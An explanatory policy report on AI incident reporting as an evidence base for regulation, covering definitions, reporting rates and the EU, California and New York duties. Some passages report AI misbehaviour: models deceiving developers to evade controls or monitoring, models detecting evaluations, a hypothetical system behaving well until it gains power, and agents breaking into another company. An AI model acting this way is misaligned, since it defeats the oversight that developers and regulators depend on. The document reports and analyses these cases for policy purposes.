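# Incident reporting as the evidence base for AI regulation

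## What is incident reporting, and how could it lead to regulation?

Incident reporting is the practice of telling an organisation responsible for safety that something has gone wrong, or nearly has. Airlines, hospitals, drug companies and nuclear plant operators have done it for decades, partly because the law requires it and partly by choice. American drug companies have had to report adverse reactions to the Food and Drug Administration since 1962, and car manufacturers have had to report dangerous defects since 1974 (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, 2025). The European Union, California and New York have now placed a similar duty on some AI developers.

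An incident report does not require anyone to behave differently, whereas a binding rule is a legal requirement on conduct, such as a compulsory safety test before release. The argument for basing rules on reports is that governments know far less than AI companies about what AI systems do once people use them, and an authority that collects reports can find out which dangers are real before it writes rules about them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, describes reporting as a starting point for regulation that need not itself impose further requirements on firms. Gailmard and colleagues go further, arguing that reports would supply the empirical basis that AI regulation now lacks. Three of the four researchers in that group also worked on the California report, so the two sources are not independent.

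### Incidents, near misses and exposure

An incident is an event in which an AI system, product or activity caused harm or departed from safe operation. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. For example, it would be a near miss if an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own by operating other software, deleted a hospital's records and a technician restored them before any doctor needed them.

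Definitions differ on whether an event that could have caused harm but didn't counts as an incident. In its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that collects news reports of such events, reserves "incident" for actual harm and calls potential harm a "hazard". The AI Incident Database, a public collection that volunteers help to fill, also accepts near harm. Laws differ too. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" mainly by harm that has occurred, while California's "critical safety incident" also covers one kind of deception by a model before any harm. The definition greatly affects how much is reported to an authority. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim (2025) cite in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems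 for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, 82% of reported safety incidents resulted in no harm, so a definition limited to actual harm would have excluded them.

Exposure is the amount of use in which incidents could occur, such as miles driven or agent runs. An incident rate is the number of incidents divided by exposure. Without knowing exposure, a reader of an incident list can't tell a system that failed ten times in a thousand runs from one that failed ten times in a million.

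Most reporting systems rely on passive surveillance, in which an agency collects reports that others choose or are required to send. Bommasani and colleagues note that this is cheap because the agency does not have to monitor continuously, but it learns only what others notice and decide to report. Active surveillance means searching records or systems for incidents without waiting for a report. The United States uses both for vaccine safety. Doctors and patients can report suspected reactions to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, while researchers on the separate Vaccine Safety Datalink project repeatedly test health data for problems as they accumulate. AI companies also search their own systems, using automated monitors that review stored logs for failures that faster filters missed, but the results stay inside the company unless it reports them.

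### Three uses of a report

Some reports are urgent because an emergency is under way. If an AI agent has broken into a computer network and is still there, the authority needs a short notice within hours, even if some details are wrong. Wei and Heim suggest that developers file a first report soon after they discover a severe incident, so that officials can decide whether to respond. The developers would add their findings later.

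A report can also support enforcement against a single developer. The authority must then determine whether that developer broke a duty, so it needs the developer's name and evidence that will hold up in a dispute.

To draw lessons that support general rules, analysts usually need many incident reports that are in a comparable form and give causes. The reports should preferably cover near misses too, but they often don't need to name the firm.

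These uses conflict. A company that expects a fine has a reason to report as little as possible, and Wei and Heim found that systems which pursue both accountability and learning are rare. American aviation separates the two. Pilots and other staff send confidential reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs, and with some exceptions the aviation regulator may not use those reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. When the railway regulator copied the arrangement, only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and some later withdrew because they thought the programme ineffective. The aviation model evidently depends on an industry that wants it, and Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers, who compete hard and share little technical information, would join as readily.

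Lawmakers sometimes intend one set of reports to serve several purposes. Under a US law passed in 2000, vehicle manufacturers report information about defects, injuries and deaths to the road safety regulator, which is to use it both to find defective vehicles and to inform its rulemaking. The difference between these uses matters for AI because only a general rule changes what the whole industry must do. A recall or a fine can remove one dangerous product and leave every competitor free to sell something similar.

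### The steps from event to rule

Someone has to notice an incident before it can lead to a rule. The developer, or the company that deployed the system, normally has the best chance of noticing because it holds the logs. Automated monitoring catches only some incidents. In a study of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. The signs of a failure may also be spread across a model's developer, a cloud provider and the makers of an app, none of whom can see all of them. The detection lag is the time between an incident and its discovery by someone able to report it.

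The company then compares the event with the legal definition. It decides for itself whether it owes a report that would embarrass it, and vague wording makes it easy to say no. Wei and Heim describe how car manufacturers responded to unclear American reporting requirements by denying that defects existed or that the defects concerned safety. One manufacturer later recalled vehicles for the same issues the regulator had raised. If the definition is very broad, however, trivial reports bury the serious ones. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a narrow list of harms and widening it through regular reviews. This is hard to reconcile with their own warning that the criteria must be broad enough to catch unforeseen risks, which are the most useful ones to hear about. Even when an event is clearly reportable, it may be unclear how to count it. Sidhu and colleagues list as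 an open problem whether one failure that recurs across many deployments is one incident or many.

The company then has to send the report to the authority. The time between discovery of the incident and receipt of the report is the reporting lag. A penalty for not reporting gives companies a reason to report, but fear of lawsuits discourages them. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) observe in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that uncertainty about liability can discourage organisations from documenting and sharing what went wrong. There is some evidence for this from medicine, where 72% of physicians in one survey said they would be more likely to report if courts could not obtain the reports. Companies may also keep fewer records, which harms every later step.

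Investigation moves some of the control to the authority, though the company still holds most of the evidence. A report alone establishes that something failed, but a rule-maker needs to know why in order to decide what conduct to require. Finding out takes staff and money. Bommasani and colleagues estimate that administering and reviewing mandatory cyber incident reports in the United States will cost billions of dollars over ten years, though they expect the benefits to be larger. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, favours an investigative safety board for significant AI incidents, partly because its findings could help policymakers write effective regulations. The American board that investigates transport accidents has no regulatory power, which makes companies more willing to cooperate but means that another body must act on its findings.

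Analysts must then combine the reports, which requires the reports to be consistent, and often they are not. For example, the European Commission's template includes an "end date" for the incident, which Sidhu and colleagues note a company could take to mean the day the harm stopped or the day an engineer fixed the system. Reports may also go to different agencies. Wei and Heim count 22 American federal agencies that together have at least 45 cyber reporting requirements, some of which overlap.

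In the last step, a regulator or legislature decides what to do. Requiring companies to report incidents does not oblige the government to respond. It may conclude that existing law already covers the problem. It may find that a harm is rarer than people feared, a possibility that Gailmard and colleagues mention and that would count against a new rule. Or it may want to act but lack the legal power, the votes or the time.

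### What a rising count can mean

An invented example shows how many incidents these steps can remove. Suppose that companies run AI agents a million times in a year, and 1,000 of those runs end in an event that the law requires them to report. The companies notice half of these events, or 500. They judge 40% of those, or 200, to be reportable and wrongly dismiss the rest. They then report half of the 200, so the authority receives 100 reports. The reporting rate, which is the share of qualifying incidents that reach the authority, is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10%. Because these rates multiply, fixing one step helps only to a limited extent. If the companies noticed every event but changed nothing else, the authority would still receive only 200 reports.

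The same arithmetic gives the expected number of reports:

reports = exposure × qualifying events per unit of exposure × share noticed × share judged reportable × share sent

Now suppose that the authority receives 200 reports the following year. Any of four changes could have produced the increase.

| What changed | Agent runs | Qualifying events | Noticed | Judged reportable | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
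| Nothing (first year) | 1 million | 1,000 | 500 | 200 | 100 |
| Incidents became twice as frequent per run | 1 million | 2,000 | 1,000 | 400 | 200 |
| Companies ran agents twice as often | 2 million | 2,000 | 1,000 | 400 | 200 |
| Companies noticed every event | 1 million | 1,000 | 1,000 | 400 | 200 |
| The law added 1,000 near misses to the definition | 1 million | 2,000 | 1,000 | 400 | 200 |

The right response differs from row to row. If each run has become more dangerous, the authority should look for the cause in the systems. If use has doubled, harm has doubled even though each run is as safe as before, and limits on where companies deploy agents may help more than changes to the agents. If detection has improved, the danger has not grown, but it was always larger than the first year's count suggested. If the definition has widened, only the law has changed. Legislatures do make such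 changes. California, for example, has amended its data breach law several times to cover new kinds of information, such as biometric identifiers.

A steady count of reports does not show that the number of incidents is steady, either. If incidents doubled while the share that companies noticed fell from a half to a quarter, the authority would receive 100 reports in both years.

In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate some of these influences in a real example. They asked how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm when American users sought support about them. They searched the OECD's news-based monitor and found eight matching records for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After removing duplicates and general articles, they were left with one individual case for 2024 and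 three for 2025.

They then estimated the totals from other data. OpenAI had published the share of its weekly users whose conversations showed signs of suicidal planning (about 0.15%) and figures on how often its models responded badly. The researchers applied both to all the main chatbots. By this estimate, relevant conversations rose from about 4 million to 12 million, and those with a harmful response rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. Harmful responses grew by a factor of 1.7 while relevant conversations tripled, so the rate of harm per conversation fell to about 56% of its earlier level.

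The estimate relies heavily on one company's figures, and chatbots that play a character, which are popular with teenagers, may behave quite differently from ChatGPT. Mengesha and colleagues report medium confidence in it. When they allowed for error in the inputs, their model gave a 58.6% probability that use had risen while harm per use fell, and a 9.8% probability that both had risen. The remaining cases were inconclusive. Even so, someone who had only the news records would have seen danger rising sharply while each conversation was probably becoming safer, even though the total number of harmful ones went up.

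To tell such cases apart, an authority needs to know how much people use the systems and what share of events goes unreported, and the reports contain neither figure. Even with both figures, it might receive the reports too late to prevent the next event. Prompt reports might describe only small failures, while the catastrophe that worries legislators has never happened and may not resemble anything on file. The government might also leave an accurate warning unanswered for years. Incident reports can lead to rules before a disaster only if the data are complete enough, early enough and informative enough about rare and severe harm, and if governments act on them in time. Medicine, transport, energy and cybersecurity have tested these conditions for decades, and AI began to test them in 2026.

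## Why would regulation wait for incident evidence, and what do critics answer?

In September 2024, California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill aimed largely at dangers nobody had yet observed. He wrote that the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had told him in an open letter that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Also that September, Newsom requested the study that became the California report.

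Evidence-triggered regulation is a policy of adding binding duties when specified evidence of risk appears. Until then, the government mostly holds off on new duties and collects evidence, including incident reports. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes Newsom, Lofgren and several others who want strong evidence before strong rules, and argues that setting the standard of evidence too high makes the evidence harder to get.

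### The case for waiting, and the replies

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a fuller case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, and would rather governments invest in resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb and recover from harm.

Supporters of waiting for incident evidence doubt that anyone can identify the right risks before people use a system. Epic, a health software company, had a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The training data had included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, a clue that would not exist when the tool was needed. Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved erratically in long conversations, which its developers evidently hadn't expected anyone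 to hold. A legislature is unlikely to foresee what the developers missed. Early rules can also write the wrong categories into law. If a statute labels all AI in insurance "high-risk", it treats software that decides claims like software that reads scanned forms.

Casper and colleagues accept part of the case for waiting. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In food law, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They argue that ignorance can be a fair reason to postpone substantive rules but is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because these produce the missing information. Their 15 proposals include registering advanced models, protecting whistleblowers and reporting incidents, but also compulsory risk assessments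 by independent third parties, a binding rule on conduct that goes well beyond a duty to report. Bommasani and colleagues add that waiting, too, can entrench early choices, as on the early internet, where initial technical decisions persisted even as their risks emerged.

Another argument for waiting is that a mistaken restriction can do harm. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), a later essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the US government once treated encryption software as a danger. It imposed export controls, proposed compulsory backdoors and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption later made online banking possible. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that a restriction based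 on anticipated harm needs a stronger justification than one based on demonstrated harm, especially when it restricts toolmakers because of what others might do with their tools.

Critics of waiting prefer to cite tobacco, where companies suppressed independent research and delay led to deaths. Each side cites the precedent that suits it, but neither is evidence of which one AI will resemble. Bommasani and colleagues use the tobacco and oil industries as warnings about transparency, but state that they do not assume AI companies have the same motives.

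Another reason to wait for incidents is that observed failures might settle arguments that forecasts can't. Narayanan and Kapoor write that estimates of catastrophic AI risk often differ by orders of magnitude because forecasters have neither similar past events to count nor a precise model to calculate from. They compare these estimates to the case of an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of striking Earth in 2032. Further measurements resolved that question. Events can also prompt rules without any agreement on forecasts. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market fall in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading. Narayanan and Kapoor still do not expect evidence to reconcile the two camps on AI risk, because their assumptions differ too much.

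Casper and colleagues reply that the failures people observe are a biased sample. They also cite Bing. Microsoft fixed the chatbot but never published a report on the technical and institutional choices that had led to its behaviour. The case supports both sides, because use revealed a fault that testing had missed, but outsiders learned little about its cause. A clean record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before the 1986 launch that destroyed it, and Casper and colleagues count that record among the reasons engineers neglected safety warnings.

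The two sides largely agree on reporting itself. Narayanan and Kapoor list adverse event reporting among the measures that would help however AI develops. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a summary of points on which AI researchers from many countries agree, also recommends that governments set up reporting by the developers of the most advanced models. The two sides still disagree about how much else governments should require while the reports come in.

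### Must the evidence be harm?

Some advocates of waiting appear to want evidence of harm that has already happened. Lofgren objected in her letter that evidence of mass casualties was lacking. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, would leave existing rules alone until policymakers understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. He complains that the discussion still rests on research questions and hypotheticals.

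Bommasani and colleagues also tell policymakers to focus on marginal risk, but they accept many more kinds of evidence for it, including modelling, simulation, historical comparison and adversarial testing, in which experts try to make a system fail. They note that people can reliably predict that a nuclear weapon would cause extensive harm without watching one explode.

Whether a trigger for regulation counts only incidents or also test results affects when it would fire. By mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and Anthropic had added safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Bommasani and colleagues treat such results as growing evidence that AI could help novices make weapons. Neither result was an incident, so a government that waited for incidents would have had nothing to act on. A government that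 also counted tests would at least have had to decide whether these results were enough.

Tests have their own weaknesses. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that models can often detect when someone is evaluating them, so a test may understate the harm they would do in use. A test may also overstate the harm, since a model that answers virology questions well may be of little help to someone who lacks materials and laboratory skill. A broader standard of evidence gives earlier warnings, but it brings back some of the disagreement that relying on observed harm was supposed to end.

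### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review by a group that includes nominees from more than 30 countries, calls the problem of when to act the "evidence dilemma". According to the 2026 edition, acting too early can entrench "ineffective interventions", while waiting for conclusive data can leave society vulnerable. The 2025 edition, which Bommasani and colleagues quote, went further and warned that a sudden leap in capabilities could make it impossible to reduce the risk by the time strong evidence arrived.

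For most risks, evidence isn't accumulating quickly enough to ease the dilemma. According to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026), the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report found little systematic data on how common or severe most AI harms are. It also found that policymakers have limited access to information about how companies test and monitor their systems.

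Casper and colleagues argue that the shortage of evidence is partly a result of not regulating. Companies hold much of the evidence and have little reason to publish what embarrasses them, so a government that demands proof before it requires disclosure may wait indefinitely. Casper and colleagues also describe a "Deny and Delay Playbook" that industries used in the debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. A cancer doctor who testified to Congress about smoking in 1965 opposed any action without "reasonably positive evidence", and they print his words beside Lofgren's to show how alike the two sound. The resemblance is a reason to ask who benefits from delay, but it does not show that Lofgren was wrong about SB 1047. Casper and colleagues also warn against treating everyone who calls for evidence as a single camp.

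Specifying in advance what evidence would trigger regulation would meet part of the critics' objection, because opponents of regulation could not keep raising the standard of proof. Seventeen researchers, several of whom later worked on the California report, took a step toward this in 2024 by calling for a blueprint that would match policy responses to different conditions. Casper and colleagues find the proposal too vague to use, since it is unclear what would count as completing it. Some AI companies have gone further with their own products, publishing safety frameworks that are supposed to require specific precautions once a model crosses a named threshold.

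### The objection to reporting duties themselves

Developers can object even to a duty to report. Casper and colleagues consider two such objections, but because they favour the duty, they may not give the strongest versions.

The first objection is that the paperwork would burden developers. Casper and colleagues answer that documentation burdens a company far less than limits on what it may build, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly committed to more demanding practices, such as risk assessments. This answer is fair for the largest companies but weaker for a small firm with no compliance staff. Reporting can also be expensive in absolute terms. Bommasani and colleagues expect cyber incident reporting to cost billions of dollars in the United States.

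The second complaint is that reports would lead to more regulation and lawsuits. Casper and colleagues reply that reports can lead to a law only if officials find the information persuasive, and that a democratic society should not need protection from information about the products it uses. That is a good reason for the public to want reports, but Casper and colleagues in effect concede that reports can lead to regulation. Under evidence-triggered regulation, reports that reveal enough danger are meant to lead to rules, so a company that dislikes the likely rule has a reason to file few reports and include little information in them.

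A company may avoid documenting problems with its products. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice to businesses that an engineer's email about a design fault could later help an opposing lawyer. They cite *Grimshaw v. Ford*, which the carmaker lost, as an example of internal documents about a danger counting against a company in court. They propose making documentation compulsory and letting outsiders examine it, which requires an authority that can tell when a record is missing.

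### When waiting pays

The argument can also be framed as a decision under uncertainty. In an invented example, a new kind of AI agent has a 20% chance of being dangerous. If it is, it does 20 units of harm a year until a rule stops it. The rule costs 10 units, works perfectly and takes effect at once.

Adopting the rule now costs 10. Waiting a year for incident reports costs nothing if the agent proves safe and 30 if it proves dangerous (20 in harm and 10 for the rule). The probability of danger is 0.2, so the expected cost of waiting is 0.2 × 30, or 6. Waiting is the better choice because this is less than the 10 for adopting the rule now. The first row of the table shows this case, and each of the other rows changes one or two of its assumptions.

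| Situation | Expected cost of acting now | Expected cost of waiting a year |
|---|---|---|
| A year of incidents reveals whether the agent is dangerous | 10 | 6 |
| Incidents reveal nothing, and the government adopts the rule anyway | 10 | 14 |
| A dangerous agent does 100 units of lasting harm in the first year | 10 | 22 |
| The rule takes two years to write, and harm doubles every year | 22 | 30 |

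In the last row, even a government that acts now faces two years of possible harm while it writes the rule. Waiting adds a third year, when the possible harm is greatest. The growth in harm matters as much as the delay. If harm stayed at 20 a year, the same two-year delay would make the costs 18 for acting now and 14 for waiting. The example favors early action in one way by assuming that a rule written without incident reports works as well as one written after a year of them.

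Waiting pays, then, under three conditions: early incidents are informative, harm is recoverable, and the response is faster than the growth of risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect incidents to be informative because organisations try a system on minor tasks before they trust it with major ones, so it should fail first where little is at stake. If a robot told to fetch paperclips stole them from the shop, its owners would shut it down long before it controlled anything important. A system that behaved well until it had gained power would give no such warning, but Narayanan and Kapoor regard detecting deception as an engineering problem that developers can learn to solve. Regulators must also learn of the incidents. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warned that similar events could go unreported under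 a narrow reading of European law. And if a few extreme events account for most of the harm, even a complete record of small incidents may reveal little about the extreme ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some harms would not be recoverable. An AI agent that controlled almost every consumer device could destroy data on a catastrophic scale, and the later bankruptcy of the company responsible would do little to make up for the loss. They would prevent any company from gaining that much control, a policy that has to be in place before an incident occurs.

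They are confident about speed because adoption has been slow. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. They accept that safety regulation would be harder if adoption outpaced regulators, and that slow regulation is already a problem. In their 2026 essay, they concede more about deliberate misuse. An attacker does not have to wait for organisations to change how they work, and adversaries can match the most advanced AI within months, whereas rules often take years.

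Governments can shorten the response by preparing for it before anyone knows which rule will be needed. *Radical Optionality*, a policy paper, assumes that AI could transform society within ten years, that its risks are deeply uncertain and that some government oversight is inevitable. It therefore emphasises building institutions that can govern a broad range of outcomes. Kapoor and Narayanan also want governments to build early warning systems and fund defences in advance. But they observed in May 2026 that the US federal government had taken no concrete action even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency and auditing.

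## What must AI developers report, to whom and how fast?

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois all require some AI developers to report incidents. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers companies that supply "high-risk" AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants. Article 55 covers companies that supply the most capable general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots and agents. The state laws apply to frontier developers, meaning companies that train models using more than a set amount of computing power.

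### High-risk systems in the EU

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system (the company that sells it under its own name) to report any serious incident to the market surveillance authority. This is the national body that enforces product rules in the country where the incident happened. A system is high-risk if it serves a purpose on a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, lending or dispatching ambulances, or if it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device.

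Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with its latest changes marked, contains the definition in Article 3(49). An incident or malfunction of an AI system is "serious" if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these results:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
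- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Because the definition includes a fundamental rights category, the provider of a hiring tool that illegally rejects women would have to file a report, even though the tool injures nobody. The definition excludes near misses, however serious.

The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused or probably caused the incident. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, became aware of the incident. It is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", roughly an illegal practice that harms people in several countries. A provider that doesn't yet have all the facts may send an incomplete report and finish it later.

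Article 73 also requires the provider to investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. Before it tells the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule protects the evidence that a rule-maker would need. The national authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, which can include a recall under EU product law. It must also notify the European Commission immediately, so the Commission could build a record for the whole EU, although Article 73 does not require anyone to publish it.

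Article 73 requires some providers to report only fundamental rights breaches. This applies if the system is a medical device, or if the provider already has an equivalent reporting duty under another EU law. These providers report deaths and injuries under the other law, so anyone counting AI incidents would have to combine several sets of records.

The definition also leaves much open to interpretation. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) describes many of its terms as undefined or vague, and reports broad criticism from industry. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) objects that the Commission's draft guidance assumes one system causing one event. It gives the example of German fuel retailers whose pricing algorithms reacted to each other until prices rose, without anyone arranging it. No single system malfunctioned, so it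 is hard to tell which provider, if any, should have reported.

### A duty with almost nothing to apply to

The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) appeared almost two months late, and only as a draft. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026. No final version seems to have appeared. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still lists the guidance as a draft on a page that reflects the law's July 2026 amendments.

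The draft covers what counts as a serious incident, how to judge causation and when a provider "becomes aware" of an event. Until the Commission settles when a provider becomes aware, companies can disagree about when the deadline starts, and national authorities may also interpret it differently. Spain's AI supervisor has already published a guide to reporting serious incidents, which Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides* describes.

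The July amendments matter more than the missing guidance. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk and set requirements for them, to 2 December 2027 for the list of sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. In the recitals of the law's official text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), legislators explain that technical standards were late and that countries had been slow to set up the bodies that would check compliance.

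Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026 because it is outside the postponed part of the Act. But it covers only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk do not apply yet. The reporting duty therefore seems to cover almost no systems until December 2027.

Even then, the reporting duty will not cover every high-risk system. Under the amended Act, high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A company that began selling a hiring tool in November 2027 and never redesigned it might never have to report an incident. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A low count of incidents in 2028 would therefore be weak evidence that high-risk systems are safe, because the providers of many systems in use would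 not have to report incidents.

The Omnibus also changed where some reports go. If a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model, it will usually report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. The same applies to AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Article 73 no longer applies directly to AI in machinery, but according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the amendments, the Commission must write an equivalent duty into the EU's machinery rules.

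### The most capable models in the EU

Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone it. It covers providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. They must track and document serious incidents and report relevant information about them, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

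The article's only deadline is "without undue delay". The numbers come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. A company that doesn't sign must show compliance in another way. Signatories promise a first report within a fixed number of days after they learn that their model was involved in an incident:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
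- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes theft of a model's weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights

Developers send updates at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and a final report is due within 60 days after that. The European Commission has published a template for these reports, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*.

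The five-day category has no counterpart in Article 3(49), which lists only harms that have already occurred. A company could delay investigators under the Act by disputing whether a breach "led to" harm, but this would be harder under the Code.

The definition also doesn't match the duty, because Article 3(49) refers to an incident or malfunction of an AI *system*, the finished product, while Article 55 regulates companies that supply *models*, the component inside it. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. A company could rely on either point to avoid reporting an accident in its own laboratory.

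### California

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the EU's. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

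Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The term covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury
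- a frontier model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring

Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its output, so a thief who copies them has the model.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

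Deception is the only kind of event on the list that a developer must report before anybody is hurt. The law requires a report only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. At least at first, the developer decides whether each condition is met.

Summaries of SB 53 disagree about whether companies must report the theft of model weights when it damages only property, probably because the law contains two definitions of "critical safety incident". The second, in the whistleblower provisions of California Labor Code section 1107, includes damage to property or its loss. But that definition helps determine which employees the law protects when they speak out, and does not widen what companies must report.

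Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The developer may amend its report when it learns more, but SB 53 does not require it to investigate, unlike Article 73 of the EU AI Act.

The state's reporting form must ask for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description in plain language, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The office could ask for more, but the law does not require it to. The required items do not include the date of discovery, without which the office cannot calculate how long detection took or check whether the developer met the 15-day deadline. They also omit the cause and any measure of exposure, both of which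 a rule-maker would want.

Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes an online portal that both developers and members of the public can use to submit reports. Cal OES must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's.

Only large frontier developers face a penalty for failing to report. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million, and the state's attorney general must sue to obtain it. The maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

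California keeps the reports confidential by exempting them from its public records law. The office and the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. From January 2027 the office must also send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. Few companies train models this large, so the office may have to leave out a lot of detail to keep them anonymous.

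SB 53 gives the state one source of information that does not depend on an incident. Large frontier developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months, unless the developer tells the office it will follow another reasonable schedule. The summaries could reveal a danger before it causes an incident, although the company makes the assessment and writes the summary itself.

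### New York, Illinois and the path to new rules

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also uses the term "critical safety incident", but it gives developers 72 hours to report one after they determine that it has occurred. A developer covered by both states' laws would therefore have to report to New York well before California's deadline. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, requires companies above a computing threshold to report critical safety incidents.

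The table compares the two EU duties with California's, the only one of the three state laws described here in full.

| | EU, Article 73 | EU, Article 55 and the Code | California, SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Critical safety incident involving a frontier model |
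| Recipient | National authority, or the AI Office for some systems | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority such as the police |
| Deadline | 2, 10 or 15 days | "Without undue delay"; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the Code | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger |
| Publication | None required | None required | Anonymised annual report from 2027 |
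| Power to turn reports into rules | Commission can add uses to the high-risk list | Commission can change which models the duty covers | None; the legislature must act |

The EU has the clearest path from a report to a binding rule. Article 7 of the AI Act lets the Commission add new uses to the high-risk list without a new law. In doing so, it must consider, among other factors, harm documented in reports to national authorities. Every provider of a system for an added use would then have to meet the Act's requirements on matters such as testing and human oversight. The European Parliament or the national governments can block the change, normally within three months. The Commission can use this power only to apply existing requirements to more systems. If reports revealed a danger that those requirements did not address, it would have to propose new legislation.

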